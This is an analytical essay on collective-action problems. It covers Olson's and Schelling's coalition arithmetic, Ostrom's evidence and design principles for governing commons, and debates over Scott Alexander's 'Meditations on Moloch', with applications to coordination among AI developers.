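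Schelling wrote of enforceable contracts, coercion or a golden rule as ways to hold a coalition together, since any member would gain by defecting while the others stayed. But a coalition of exactly four can hold together without these if its members agree to cooperate only as long as all of them do. A member who considers leaving then expects the other three to stop, which would reduce its payoff from 1 to 0, so it stays. The others' warning is believable because three cooperators gain nothing by carrying on, and would lose if each gave up slightly more than 3 to cooperate. If a member instead expected the other three to carry on, the coalition would fail, because leaving would raise that member's payoff from 1 to 3.

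A coalition of five cannot protect itself in this way. A member who leaves raises their payoff from 2 to 4, and the remaining four still get 1 each by cooperating. They would lose that if they stopped, so a threat to stop is hard to believe. Leaving also raises a player's payoff from 3 to 5 in a coalition of six, and from 4 to 6 in a coalition of all seven. Unless something binds them, members have reason to leave until four remain, at which point the group's total payoff is 16 instead of the 28 it could have had.

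The four who remain get 1 each while the three outsiders get 4, so every player would like to be one of the three. A player who can convincingly refuse to join, as a parent can by making other plans for the day, may leave the burden to the rest. One answer is an agreement that takes effect only if all seven sign, so that refusing would bring a player 0 instead of 4. But the other six could still go ahead without the refuser and get 3 each, so they would have to commit in advance not to. Olson also saw that if any one member can block the agreement, each can demand a bribe for signing.

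Schelling observed that a first coalition can also be too large, because the people left outside may then have no reason to form one of their own. With an eighth player added and four cooperating, the four outsiders get 4 each and would get 5 each if they all joined. If five cooperate, the three outsiders already get 5 each and would still get 5 if they all joined, so they gain nothing by organising.

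### A few unequal developers

The few large AI developers form at least an intermediate group in Olson's terms, because each notices what the others release and how fast they grow. Olson left the outcome open for such groups. Arguments that AI developers cannot hold back together sometimes rely on his most pessimistic conclusion, which he drew for latent groups. Developers can, however, see only part of what their rivals do. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) argues that having a small number of labs makes violations of an agreement observable, but that the labs would still bear the cost of negotiating and verifying each deal.

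Inequality can reduce the number of companies that have to agree. Schelling noted that a player who affects others twice as much and is affected twice as much counts as two. Suppose one company has the weight of three of the seven players and four small companies each have a weight of one. The large company breaks even if it cooperates alone, and it needs only one small partner to reach *k*. If its weight is four, it gains by cooperating alone. It contributes 12 and receives 16, a net gain of 4, while each of the three remaining small companies also gains 4 without contributing. The group is then privileged, and the small companies are exploiting the large one.

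A leading AI developer might play this part. In one pattern of behaviour modelled in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the leader races to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can support, then pauses until either the research or its rival catches up, while the follower always races. But a company's size helps only if it also has a large stake in safety. Players can also have unequal costs, and in one of Schelling's diagrams the tenth of the population with the highest costs never gains by joining. The company with the most revenue to lose from a slowdown could be in that position.

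Olson's inequality assumes that whoever contributes actually gets the good, so it is also not enough that the leader would gain more from safety than it would lose by pausing. If a lone pause changes little, as Favaro and Clark argued, the company would bear the loss without getting the safety, however large its share of the benefit.

Whether rivals can undo a pause depends on what the coalition's members give up. Schelling compared whalers who limit their catch with shipowners who pay for a lighthouse. Whalers who hold back won't benefit, however many there are, if enough boats outside the agreement hunt without limit. But a fixed number of shipowners can cover the cost of a lighthouse no matter how many other ships use it. Safety research that developers jointly fund and publish is similar to the lighthouse, and a few developers could profitably start it. A slowdown is more like whaling,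 because customers whom the cautious companies turn away can go to their competitors.

Olson found the same weakness in agreements to restrict output. A single firm that stays out can expand until it has taken the whole benefit, so such agreements usually need almost every firm to join. He made an exception for cases where the outsider's costs rise steeply as it expands. Similarly, an AI slowdown could survive with fewer members if outsiders cannot quickly obtain more chips and data centres, because they could not quickly take over what the members have given up.

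## Ostrom's evidence that people can govern a commons

Olson and Schelling worked out what it would take for members of a group to all hold back. Elinor Ostrom looked for groups that had done it, and she began before Hardin published his essay. As a graduate student in the early 1960s, she studied water companies and towns near Los Angeles that were pumping from the same underground basin and had to stop seawater seeping in. In 1981 a colleague asked why she was so sure that their arrangements still worked fifteen years later, and she had no good answer. Her student William Blomquist checked and found that they did. When she joined a National Academy of Sciences panel in 1985, she realised that anthropologists, historians and sociologists had already described many such cases, mostly without reading one another's work. Her colleagues' list of these studies eventually grew to almost 5,000.

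### Three models and two remedies

In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) complained that policymakers treated Hardin's pasture, the prisoner's dilemma and Olson's logic of collective action as descriptions of the world. She thought these models were useful for explaining how sensible people can arrive at a result none of them wants. But each model holds some conditions fixed to make the analysis possible, and people who used the models as metaphors assumed that those sharing a real resource couldn't change those conditions either. Fishermen who share a bay may well be able to change the rules they fish under, unlike the suspects in the prisoner's dilemma, who can't alter the prosecutor's terms because they are in jail.

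In 1980, for example, Canada's fisheries minister, Roméo LeBlanc, warned that fishermen who were free to take what they wanted would destroy their neighbours and themselves. Ostrom objected that he was wrongly implying that all Canadian fisheries were like this.

People who saw a trap of this kind usually recommended one of two solutions, and often called theirs the only one. The political scientist William Ophuls wanted a government with strong coercive powers, while the economist Robert J. Smith wanted private property. Ostrom pointed out that these could not both be the only solution, and she argued that both men assumed too much.

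She examined the first remedy with a small game. Two herders get 10 each if both limit their herds, and 0 each if neither does. If only one does, that herder loses 1 and the other gets 11. A government that fines overgrazers 2 solves the problem if its inspectors make no mistakes, because a herder who overgrazes alone then gets 9 instead of 11. But suppose the inspectors fine only 70% of overgrazers, and also fine 30% of the herders who kept to the limit. On average, overgrazing now costs 1.40 in fines and restraint costs 0.60. The difference of 0.80 is less than the 1 that a herder gains by overgrazing, so both overgraze. Each ends up with −1.40, which is worse than the 0 they would get without a government. With a fine of 2, the inspectors have to be right more than 75% of the time. A fine above 2.50 would work even at 70%, though innocent herders would pay more too.

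Dividing the meadow into two private halves also has hidden drawbacks. If rain falls on one half this year and the other half next year, each herder in turn has too little grass. Sharing the whole meadow spreads that risk. The herders also have to pay for fences, and fences don't work for some shared resources, such as fish.

Ostrom added a third possibility, in which the herders write their own contract and pay an arbitrator to enforce it. Either herder can refuse to sign, so neither has to accept terms worse than the payoff of 0 they get without an agreement. They know the meadow, and each can see what the other does. The contract benefits them as long as each herder's share of the arbitrator's fee is below 10. She did not claim that this was the only solution either. Herders can misjudge how many animals the meadow will support, and their monitoring can break down.

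### Törbel and Valencia

Törbel is a Swiss mountain village of about 600 people. The anthropologist Robert Netting reconstructed its history from documents dating back to 1224. For centuries its families have owned their grain fields, gardens and hay meadows privately and held the high summer pasture, the forest and the wasteland in common. On 1 February 1483 they signed articles founding an association to regulate the common land. An outsider who bought a field in Törbel gained no right to the common land, and the existing members decided whom to admit.

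A regulation of 1517 addressed the problem of Hardin's herdsman. No villager could send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter, so he could not buy extra cattle in May and fatten them on the shared pasture. The rule was easy to enforce because the herdsmen already had to count each family's cows on arrival to determine its share of the cheese at the end of the season. The official who fined people for sending too many cows kept half the fine.

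The villagers shared timber just as carefully. A forester marked the trees that were ready to cut. Teams from the eligible households felled them and piled the logs into roughly equal stacks, and a lottery decided which household got each stack. Since the teams didn't know who would get which, they had no reason to make one stack better than the others.

The villagers had used both private and common ownership for at least five centuries, and they kept in common the land whose yield was low or unreliable and which was useful only in large areas. Netting therefore did not think the common pasture was a relic they had failed to modernise. Their success depended on more than grazing rules. Villagers married late, many never married and others emigrated, which kept down the number of people who needed the pasture. Elsewhere in the Alps, some pastures were overused, for instance where several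 villages shared one without rules that covered them all.

The farmers around Valencia, in Spain, depended on a resource that was harder to share, the river Turia. It ran low in some years and flooded in others, and it had no large dam until 1951. On 29 May 1435, 84 farmers on two of its canals met in a monastery to approve written rules. These covered who had a right to water, how to divide it in good and bad years, who would maintain the canals and what fines to charge. Many were already old, and some dated from the time of Muslim rule in the city, before 1238.

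Water rights belong to the land, and each irrigated plot gets a share proportional to its size. When the river is full, farmers take what they need. When it is low, they take turns, and in a severe drought the officials give priority to the crops that need water most. If a farmer runs over his time, the next in line is likely to notice, because he is waiting for the same water.

The farmers on each of seven canals elect a chief officer, the syndic, who must own and farm land on that canal. Every Thursday morning the syndics sit as a water court outside the cathedral. There are no lawyers. The presiding officer questions the people involved, and the court decides immediately, without the syndic whose canal is in dispute. After the court session, the syndics may meet again to coordinate the canals when the river is low.

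Farmers under these institutions still fought with one another, with their officials and with villages upstream. In a dry season, a farmer could save a whole crop by stealing water, and the fine was small by comparison. Yet most farmers kept to the rules most of the time. Ostrom found the same combination of large temptations, small fines and high compliance in Switzerland, Japan and the Philippines.

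### Two fisheries

Around 100 fishermen work the coast at Alanya, in Turkey. In the early 1970s they were fighting, sometimes violently, over the best places to set their nets. The local cooperative experimented for more than ten years before it found a solution. Every September the licensed fishermen list the usable sites, spaced so that nets at one do not block fish from reaching the next, and draw lots for them. Each then moves one site east every day until January, and one site west every day until May, so everyone gets an equal chance at the migrating fish. A fisherman whose turn it is at a good site will be there early, so anyone who tries to take it will meet him. The fishermen settle the few violations at the coffeehouse.

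*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) uses Chilika Lake, in the Indian state of Orissa (now Odisha), as an example of what can happen when users have no accessible way to settle their conflicts. In the 1990s people from outside the traditional fishing communities began to compete with them for the lake. The dispute grew into serious unrest, and the violence in 1999 ended with the shooting of four community members. The national government then began to mediate, but at the time of the review its efforts had not yet been shown to work.

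Both fisheries had violent conflict, so a peaceful start does not explain Alanya's success. But its fishermen had an easier problem. They were a single occupational group with a list of who was eligible, and they only had to divide the sites among themselves. At Chilika the users disagreed about who had any right to fish, which a lottery could not settle because someone would first have to decide who could enter it.

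Ostrom classed the inshore fisheries of Nova Scotia as fragile, even though they had good local rules. Fishermen there had long decided among themselves who could fish where, but federal officials who shared LeBlanc's view did not recognize those rules.

### The eight design principles

Ostrom and her colleagues first looked for specific rules that all the successful groups shared and found none. Törbel's rule about winter hay, for example, would make no sense in Alanya. She then looked for more general features and proposed eight, which she called design principles. They rest on the idea that, even when fines are small, most users will follow a rule if they believe that most others are following it and that it benefits them. The coalition of four in the seven-player game held together on a similar condition. Users who commit to a rule on these terms need some assurance that they won't be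 the only ones keeping it.

The first principle is that the resource has clear boundaries and clear rules about who may use it. Without these, people who hold back merely leave more for newcomers. If the ten herdsmen on the invented pasture had kept to five animals each, outsiders would have had good reason to bring more.

The second is that the rules fit local conditions and require users to contribute in proportion to what they receive. A Törbel family with more cows owed more work on the paths and pastures. People who contribute more than they receive have reason to stop, and a rule that forbids harmless things gives people a reason to break it. Cox and colleagues cite a forest at Dhulikhel, in Nepal, where the municipality banned all gathering, even of the leaves and fallen twigs that villagers had always collected. Few people obeyed, and the forest came under heavy pressure.

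Under the third principle, most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. Users learn quickly when a rule has stopped working, and someone who can get a bad rule changed has less need to cheat. But this right may not exist in practice. Cox and colleagues cite critics who describe cases in which powerful local people or outside officials took over the decisions.

The fourth principle is monitoring, by the users themselves or by people who answer to them. It deters cheats and reassures everyone else that they are not being exploited. But monitoring is itself a public good, so by Olson's reasoning nobody should do it. Ostrom answered that successful groups make sure the monitor also benefits. Alanya's fishermen guard their own sites, Törbel's official kept half the fines, and in some Japanese villages the young men who patrolled the common forest could demand cash and saké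 from anyone they caught.

Graduated sanctions, the fifth principle, are penalties that start small and rise with repeated or serious violations. Even if a first fine is too small to deter anybody by itself, offenders learn that others have noticed, and everyone else learns that the monitoring works. A heavy fine might turn a member who had one bad season against the whole system. In the Japanese village of Hirano, a patrolman once found thirty people, including the heads of leading families, cutting poles in the closed forest. They needed the poles to save their vegetables, and they thought the headman had set the opening day too late. The village fined them, but the fine was a donation to the school. In other cases, Japanese villages confiscated tools and horses, and the harshest penalty was banishment.

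The sixth principle is a quick and cheap way to resolve conflicts, such as Valencia's Thursday court. Even people who mean to obey a rule will disagree about what it requires. If nobody can settle the disagreement, each person tends to read the rule in their own favour, and the others see this as cheating and feel free to do the same.

The seventh is that the government at least does not challenge the users' right to make their own rules. If an outsider or a member who dislikes a decision can get an official to overturn it, users have no assurance that holding back now will benefit them later. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1999) describes what happened when many developing countries nationalised their land and water in the 1950s and 1960s. Local rules lost their legal force, but the governments had too little money and too few staff to replace them. Forests that belonged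 to the state by law became open to anyone in practice, so nationalisation, a proposed remedy for Hardin's tragedy, created the conditions for it.

The eighth principle, for resources that are part of larger systems, is to organise governance in several layers. In Valencia, the farmers on each canal govern themselves, and the canals' syndics together deal with the river. A small group can watch its members closely, but its restraint achieves little if farmers on a canal upstream take all the water. Ostrom developed this idea into polycentric governance, in which several independent decision-making centres have overlapping authority.

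### Testing the principles

Cox and colleagues collected 91 studies relevant to the principles and drew from them 77 cases of communities managing a shared resource. For each case, they recorded whether it had succeeded in the long term and whether each principle was present, leaving a blank where the evidence was missing or unclear. They split three of the principles into two parts. The table uses their counts to show how many cases succeeded among those with each principle or part, and among those without it.

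| Feature | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| 1. Clear boundaries of the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| 2. Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| 2. Costs in proportion to benefits | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Users can help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| 4. Monitors present | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
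| 4. Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| 6. Cheap conflict resolution | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| 7. Right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| 8. Several layers of governance | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Every feature went with success more often than not. The association was strongest for accountable monitors and for costs in proportion to benefits, although few cases had data on the latter. It was weakest for the layers of governance, where the difference could more easily be due to chance. No single feature guaranteed success, and ten communities failed even though they had monitors.

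Cox and colleagues suggested rewording three of the principles. They kept the parts of the first two separate and specified that "local conditions" include a community's customs as well as its environment. They divided monitoring into watching the users and watching the resource, because groups that measured their fish or groundwater seemed to do better. They left the other five as Ostrom had written them and advised treating the whole list as a matter of probability.

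The counts cannot show that the principles caused the success. A study of 95 community forests in India found that those with guards were in worse condition, and concluded that villagers hire guards when a forest is already in trouble. Another factor could also explain both the principles and the success. Michael Taylor and Sara Singleton argued that Ostrom's successful groups succeeded because their members formed a community and were vulnerable to one another, which would also explain why they were able to set up courts and patrols. If so, a group of strangers who copied the courts and patrols might not succeed.

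The review also relied on each study's authors to judge which principles were present and whether the case had succeeded. Authors who admired Ostrom might have seen her principles wherever things went well. But about a third of the studies never mentioned the principles, and their evidence supported the principles at least as strongly as evidence from the rest. Most of the studies critical of the principles were theoretical and had little field evidence.

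Because so much information was missing, Cox and colleagues could test the principles only one at a time. Jacopo Baggio and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Success and Failure in the Commons*, looked at combinations of principles in 69 cases of fishing, forestry and irrigation. Rules that fitted local conditions, and costs in proportion to benefits, were important in all three. The importance of the other principles depended more on the resource. Clear limits on who could take part mattered most when the resource moved around, as fish do, while monitoring mattered more for forests and for water in canals. This suggests that a group should consider which of the eight principles matter for its resource, not just how many it has.

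### Talk and fines in the laboratory

Field cases differ in so many ways that the effect of any one difference is hard to isolate. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tried to separate the effects of agreement and punishment. The title refers to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's claim that covenants without the sword are only words.

In each round, eight students each received tokens to divide between a safe investment and a common pool. Buckley, Mestelman and colleagues (2014) give the payoffs in *Appropriation from a Common Pool Resource*. A token in the safe investment earned 5. If the group put *E* tokens into the pool, the pool paid out 23*E* − 0.25*E*² in total, which the players shared in proportion to the tokens each had put in. The group's net yield, meaning its gain from using the pool instead of the safe investment, was therefore 18*E* − 0.25*E*².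 The maximum net yield was 324, reached when the group put in 36 tokens, or 4.5 per player.

A selfish player would put in more, for the same reason that Hardin's herdsman adds a cow. In the Nash equilibrium each player puts in 8 tokens, for a total of 64, and the net yield is 128, about 40% of the maximum. All players knew the payoffs and played for many rounds.

The experimenters then varied what players could do besides invest. Some groups could talk face to face, either once or before every round, but their promises were not binding. In other groups, players could pay a fee to impose a larger fine on another player. When each player had 25 tokens, the average net yields, as a share of the maximum, were as follows.

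| Condition | Net yield | Net yield after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talk and no fines | 21% | 21% |
| One discussion | 55% | 55% |
| Discussion before every round | 73% | 73% |
| Fines, but no discussion | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion, with fines set by the experimenters | 85% | 67% |
| One discussion, with fines the group chose to adopt | 93% | 90% |

A single discussion more than doubled the yield, even though promises changed nobody's payoff and so should have made no difference to purely selfish players. Fines without talk reduced overuse somewhat, but the players spent so much on punishing one another that they ended up worse off than if they had been unable to impose fines. Groups that talked and then chose to have fines came close to the maximum yield and hardly needed to use them. Groups that discussed fines and turned them down reached only 56% of the maximum. The groups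 that chose fines may have done better partly because they were already more determined to cooperate.

The benefit of talk also depended on how much harm one person could do. With 10 tokens each, groups that talked before every round reached nearly 100% of the maximum. With 25 they did less well, and Buckley and colleagues put the figure at about 60%, below the original average of 73%. The payoffs help explain this, because a player with more tokens can gain more by cheating and do more harm to the others. If everyone puts in 4.5 tokens on average, each gains 40.5. A player with 10 tokens who breaks the agreement can gain about 76, which cuts the others to about 34 each. A player with 25 does best to put in about 20, which brings in about 102 and leaves the others with 23 each.

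Buckley and colleagues also calculated what would happen if some players formed a coalition and the rest acted independently, much as in Schelling's analysis. With 10 tokens each, a coalition of six could secure 95% of the maximum, because the two outsiders would soon run out of tokens. With 25 tokens each, a coalition of five could secure only 48%. This illustrates, on a small scale, Olson's point that restraint by some members is worth more when outsiders cannot expand.

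Later experiments have not always reproduced these results. When Buckley and several of the same colleagues ran a similar game with twelve players who typed messages in a chat room, the players kept using the pool about as heavily as selfish players would. This may have been because the group was larger, because the players had no face-to-face contact, or both.

The evidence for fines has weakened. Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, found that fines raised neither cooperation nor yield, whether or not the players could also talk, and that talk worked much better. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) describes an experiment by Ostrom and others in which players moved figures around a screen to harvest tokens that grew back. Talk improved the joint harvest and had lasting effects, while costly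 fines alone did not help. These results count against the idea that people will manage a shared resource well as soon as they can punish one another. They do not contradict the fifth design principle, because a laboratory player who fines a stranger is not enforcing a rule that both helped make.

### Limits of the evidence

Ostrom chose her successful cases because they had lasted. The youngest was more than 100 years old and the oldest more than 1,000. Groups that collapsed after ten years are much less likely to have left records, and studying only survivors would make any habit they shared seem important. Ostrom reduced this problem by comparing her successes with failures, as Cox and colleagues did on a larger scale. Their cases with data on who could use the resource included 33 successes and 30 failures. These cases show that ruin is avoidable and give some idea of what helps, but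 they cannot show how often self-government succeeds, because nobody drew them at random from all the world's commons.

She also limited the kinds of cases she studied. Each resource lay within one country, and between 50 and 15,000 people depended heavily on it. All the resources were renewable, so users who cut back could expect the grass or fish to recover. She left out cases where users could do major harm to outsiders, which excluded most pollution. In the cases she kept, the people who made the rules also suffered most of the harm from bad ones. Cox and colleagues said their data could not show whether the principles apply to much larger systems, although they thought several plausibly would.

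Even within these limits, success did not always last. Several studies in the review found that communities cooperated less, or overused the shared resource more, as they became more connected to outside markets. A villager who can earn a living in town has less to lose if the pasture deteriorates or the neighbours stop speaking to him. The rising value of labour has also affected Swiss villages, and those that needed unanimous consent to change their rules adapted more slowly.

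Finally, most of these groups had some help from the state. A national law gave Turkish cooperatives authority over local arrangements, and Alanya's fishermen deposited their list of sites with the mayor and the police each year. The water users whom Ostrom studied near Los Angeles relied on courts to establish how much each was pumping, and on state law to create a public body that could charge them for it. They wrote most of the terms themselves, but a company that refused to negotiate could expect the others to take it to court.

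## Multipolar traps in the 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch"

The lakes and pastures in Ostrom's successful cases had members, guards and courts. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, imagined a lake with none of these and used it in a much gloomier argument about competition. The essay connects three things he had been reading that month: the Moloch section of Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and "On Gnon" by the philosopher Nick Land, who thinks that societies decline when they defy the laws of nature.

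Moloch was an ancient god associated with child sacrifice. In the poem, he is to blame for turning what could have been a good world into one of prisons, smokestacks and asylums. Alexander asked who keeps such a world going if everyone in it hates it. He answered that nobody does, and he thought that talking about the system as if it were a person made this easier to see.

Alexander's first example is a country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anybody who breaks a rule, criticises it or fails to enforce it. All the citizens hate the rules, but none can safely be the first to stop. José Luis Ricón replied in *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, on his blog Nintil, that somebody would complain to their family over dinner, the family would not kill them, and the idea would spread from one trusted circle to the next.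 This could work because people obey the rules only because they expect others to enforce them. As in a stag hunt, but not a prisoner's dilemma, people who felt sure that the others would stop would gladly stop too.

Alexander called such situations multipolar traps, "multipolar" meaning that several powers compete and none controls the rest. In his general description, competitors all want more of some X, and one of them finds an opportunity to get it by giving up something else they value. He writes, "Those who take it prosper. Those who don't take it die out." Once all the survivors have made the same sacrifice, their relative positions are about the same as before, but all of them are worse off. The process then repeats with another value. In the shorter version in *Meditations On Moloch*, competitors who won't make the sacrifice are "outcompeted and replaced by the less scrupulous".

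The economist Robert Frank had already named part of this problem a "positional arms race", in which every country buys more bombs and the balance of power stays the same. A reader pointed to Frank's term in the comments on Stuart Armstrong's post *Moloch* (2014). In Frank's account the competitors end up poorer, and Alexander's definition adds that those who refuse to compete disappear.

### The Filter Pact

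"Meditations on Moloch" describes a lake with a thousand identical fish farms, each owned by a different company. A farm earns $1,000 a month in clean water, but its waste costs every farm on the lake, including itself, $1 a month. When all thousand pollute, none of them makes any money. A filter that costs $300 a month stops a farm's waste, so if they all install one, each earns $700. Then a farmer called Steve switches his off, which leaves him earning $999 and the others $699. When the others notice, they start switching theirs off too.

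| Farms without a filter | Monthly profit with a filter | Monthly profit without |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – |
| 1 | $699 | $999 |
| 300 | $400 | $700 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 |
| 699 | $1 | $301 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 |

A farmer who switches off his filter saves $300 and loses $1 to dirtier water, so he gains $299 however many others have done the same. But once more than 300 farms have switched off, even the polluters earn less than the $700 that each farm earned when every filter was running. Schelling's minimum coalition is 301 farms, which would earn $1 each while the 699 free riders earned $301 each. A single company that owned more than 300 of the farms would run filters on all of them whatever the other farms did, because each filter would save it more than it cost.

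Once 400 farms have stopped using their filters, a farmer named Steve is earning $600 and wants a Filter Pact. Everyone signs except Mike, who keeps polluting and earns $999. The signatories see his profits and gradually disconnect their filters again. Alexander concluded that a self-interested farmer has some reason to sign such a pact, but often has a stronger reason to stay out while the others sign.

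The pact has some monitoring, since the farmers can see who is making an extra $300, but it has no sanctions. Nobody fines signatories who break it or stops Mike from using the lake without signing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, summarised the story as one in which the fishermen fail because they can't punish defectors, but nothing in the story prevents them from trying. The pact collapses because signatories copy Mike, and a fine of $300 a month would keep their filters on. Mike alone would then cost each of the other 999 farms only $1 a month. So the story is evidence about pacts without sanctions, which we would also expect to fail under Ostrom's design principles.

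The farmers still have to agree to the fine. Ricón proposed a contract that binds nobody until all thousand have signed, after which a court fines anyone who stops filtering. Each farmer then earns $700 if everyone signs and nothing if anyone refuses. He saw that one stubborn farmer could demand payment for signing, and answered that the farmers would still earn $700,000 in total, however they divided it. That answer is inadequate because all thousand could do the same, as Olson had pointed out. If the contract took effect at 950 signatures, no single farmer could block it. But the signatories would earn $650 each and the fifty outsiders $950 each, so the farmers would compete to be among the fifty.

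Alexander had used the lake to argue against libertarianism, and Ricón meant his contract to defend it. But the contract needs a court to enforce it, and Alexander counted enforced agreements as a form of government. Their disagreement is therefore more about whether to call the solution government than about what the lake needs.

Ricón also thought that Alexander's account would be much less gloomy if it assumed people were 95% selfish instead of 100%. In the lake example, that isn't enough to stop a farmer from disconnecting his filter. If he values a dollar lost by someone else at five cents, the $999 of harm he does by disconnecting counts for about $50, against his gain of $299. He would have to value other people's dollars at about 30 cents to keep the filter on for their sake. A little goodwill does lower the fine needed to enforce the pact, to about $250.

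He wrote that one-off prisoner's dilemmas are rare and that people who deal with one another repeatedly can usually reach the cooperative outcome. This argument from repetition does not depend on goodwill. He also cited an experiment in which real prisoners faced the dilemma and many cooperated. This is more reassuring about a family or a small town than about a thousand farming companies, where one farm's conduct makes little difference to another.

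### Choice and selection

Every farmer on the lake can see the trap and chooses to enter it. In the essay's story about rats, by contrast, art disappears because the rats who make it die at a higher rate. The first rats on an island have plenty to eat and spend their spare time on art. Their numbers grow until they reach ten thousand, the most the island can feed, and then some of each generation die. One sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members die. Eventually no rat makes art, and any sect that revives it dies out within a few generations.

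No rat has to decide anything for this to happen, and the advantage can be small. If the artless rats start as 1% of the population and leave 10% more descendants per generation than the others, they make up 99% after 97 generations. With an advantage of only 1%, it takes about 920 generations.

Alexander gave fourteen examples and did not separate those that work through choice, where competitors do something harmful because it pays, from those that work through selection, where competitors who hold on to a value disappear. A rough sorting looks like this:

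| Example | What is lost | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | The better joint outcome | Choice |
| Dollar auction | Up to $10, for a $1 note | Choice |
| Fish farms | Clean water | Choice |
| Rats on a full island | Art | Selection |
| Firms under intense competition | Decent wages | Selection |
| Families bidding for homes near good schools | The benefit of a second income | Choice |
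| Farming replacing foraging | Health | Selection |
| Arms races | Money for everything else | Both |
| Cancer | The body | Selection |
| Local governments courting business | Taxes and regulation | Both |
| Education as a contest for prestige | Time and money | Choice |
| Poor research methods | Reliable findings | Both |
| Subsidies to corporations | Public money | Both |
| Congress | The national interest | Both |

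In the mixed cases, a person can either give in or be replaced by someone who will. A politician who opposes subsidies, for instance, may lose the next election to a rival who supports them. Alexander set the last four examples apart because some outside force, usually social stigma, limits the competition, so it wastes resources without destroying everything.

Ricón complained that the essay's examples mix several problems, and he had a point. Nobody in a prisoner's dilemma sacrifices a value to get ahead and then finds the advantage gone. He blamed ignorance for the dollar auction, in which the second-highest bidder also has to pay, so two people who have each bid almost a dollar keep raising their bids to avoid losing the money. Explaining this beforehand could persuade everybody not to play, but it would be too late for two people already bidding.

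His objection to the cancer example is weaker. He wrote that cells aren't aware of incentives, and that if they were, they would see that killing the body kills them too. But selection doesn't require awareness or foresight. A cell that divides faster leaves more copies of itself until the body dies.

Selection is a stronger claim than Hardin's account of the pasture, because it works almost regardless of what most competitors want. Hardin's herdsmen overgraze because of what they want, and they would leave more grass if they cared more about one another or agreed on a fine. But nearly all the rats in "Meditations on Moloch" may love art and understand exactly what is happening, and one sect that doesn't care about art is still enough to end it. Selection also need not stop where the ten herdsmen did, at nine animals each. It continues as long as some further sacrifice brings an advantage.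 Hardin came closest to this idea when he argued that conscience would die out.

A stronger claim, that those who give up a value will replace those who keep it, requires more to be true. Giving up the value has to bring a lasting advantage. Those who gain the advantage have to pass the habit on to offspring or imitators, and there must be too little room for everyone else to carry on as before. An AI company that says it can't slow down alone may mean only that slowing down would be expensive, which requires none of these conditions. They all matter if it means that less careful companies would replace it.

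### How harsh competition really is

Mowshowitz attacked the idea that any sacrifice that brings an advantage must be made. He argued that people who believe this treat the world as though competition were perfect. His sequel, *Perfect Competition*, lists the conditions this would require, including many buyers and sellers, identical products, complete information, and free entry and exit for firms. The price then falls to the cost of making one more unit, and a producer who spends anything on another goal goes out of business. He accepted that perfect competition would destroy everything of value except what people were competing for, but reasoned that competition must be imperfect because plenty of valuable things still exist.

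He went through the fourteen examples to show how often the predicted ruin does not happen. Most communities get most people to contribute. People in most Malthusian traps, where population grows until it uses up the food supply, still have lives outside work. Employers often pay more than the minimum wage, and the United States complains that its allies spend too little on their armies. Olson's theory of free riding in alliances would predict this last case, which shows that an alliance can turn an arms race into a problem of too little military spending.

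His observations are good evidence against imminent ruin, but they don't refute the argument from selection, which needs only a lasting advantage and enough time. Imperfect competition may just mean that the rats take 920 generations instead of 97. He answered that bad systems seldom last that long. When competitors must put everything into surviving, they stop raising children, maintaining roads and defending norms. Then a new threat arrives, the order collapses, and something else grows in its place. Such a collapse protects value in the long run only if outsiders or survivors remain to start again.

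Mowshowitz thinks some markets are harsher than perfect competition. Companies may spend heavily to enter a market that each hopes to dominate later, then find that too many others had the same idea and that they can't recover their money by leaving. His examples are ride-hailing and, at certain times, airlines. AI developers are few and sell different products, so their market is far from perfect competition. But they too have spent heavily in the hope of a lead, which makes ride-hailing a closer comparison than perfect competition.

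Ricón pointed out that companies, unlike rats and cells, can see where a contest is heading and change course. In early 2000 PayPal and Elon Musk's X.com were competing with hundred-hour working weeks, until their leaders came to fear a financial crash more than their rival and agreed to merge on equal terms. The story comes from Peter Thiel, who was involved, and Ricón conceded that it may be idealised. Foresight can also make things worse, because fish farmers who notice Steve's profits copy him within months, whereas a habit that spread only by inheritance would take generations.

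Scott Alexander was too optimistic about arms races. He thought the world was moving towards lower military spending and pointed to shrinking nuclear stockpiles and countries without armies. World military spending has risen in most years since he wrote the essay.

### Four restraints, and what technology does to them

Alexander knew that the world was not as bad as his traps implied, and gave four reasons. The first was excess resources, which let people spend time on things that don't help them compete. He took this from the economist Robin Hanson, who calls the present a "brief dreamtime" of unusual wealth in *Earth A Status Report* on Overcoming Bias. The others were physical limits, utility maximization (competitors often win by giving people what they want) and coordination, through anything from governments and guilds to friendships. He thought only coordination could last, because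 advancing technology would erode the other three.

He expected the dreamtime to end when population catches up with wealth. Ricón replied that people in rich countries now have fewer than two children per woman, so wealth per person should grow. Bostrom had already suggested a counterargument, that people who still want large families may pass that wish on until they make up most of the population. Population could also catch up much faster if engineers learn to copy human minds into computers. These emulated minds, or "ems", could multiply until they used all the available hardware.

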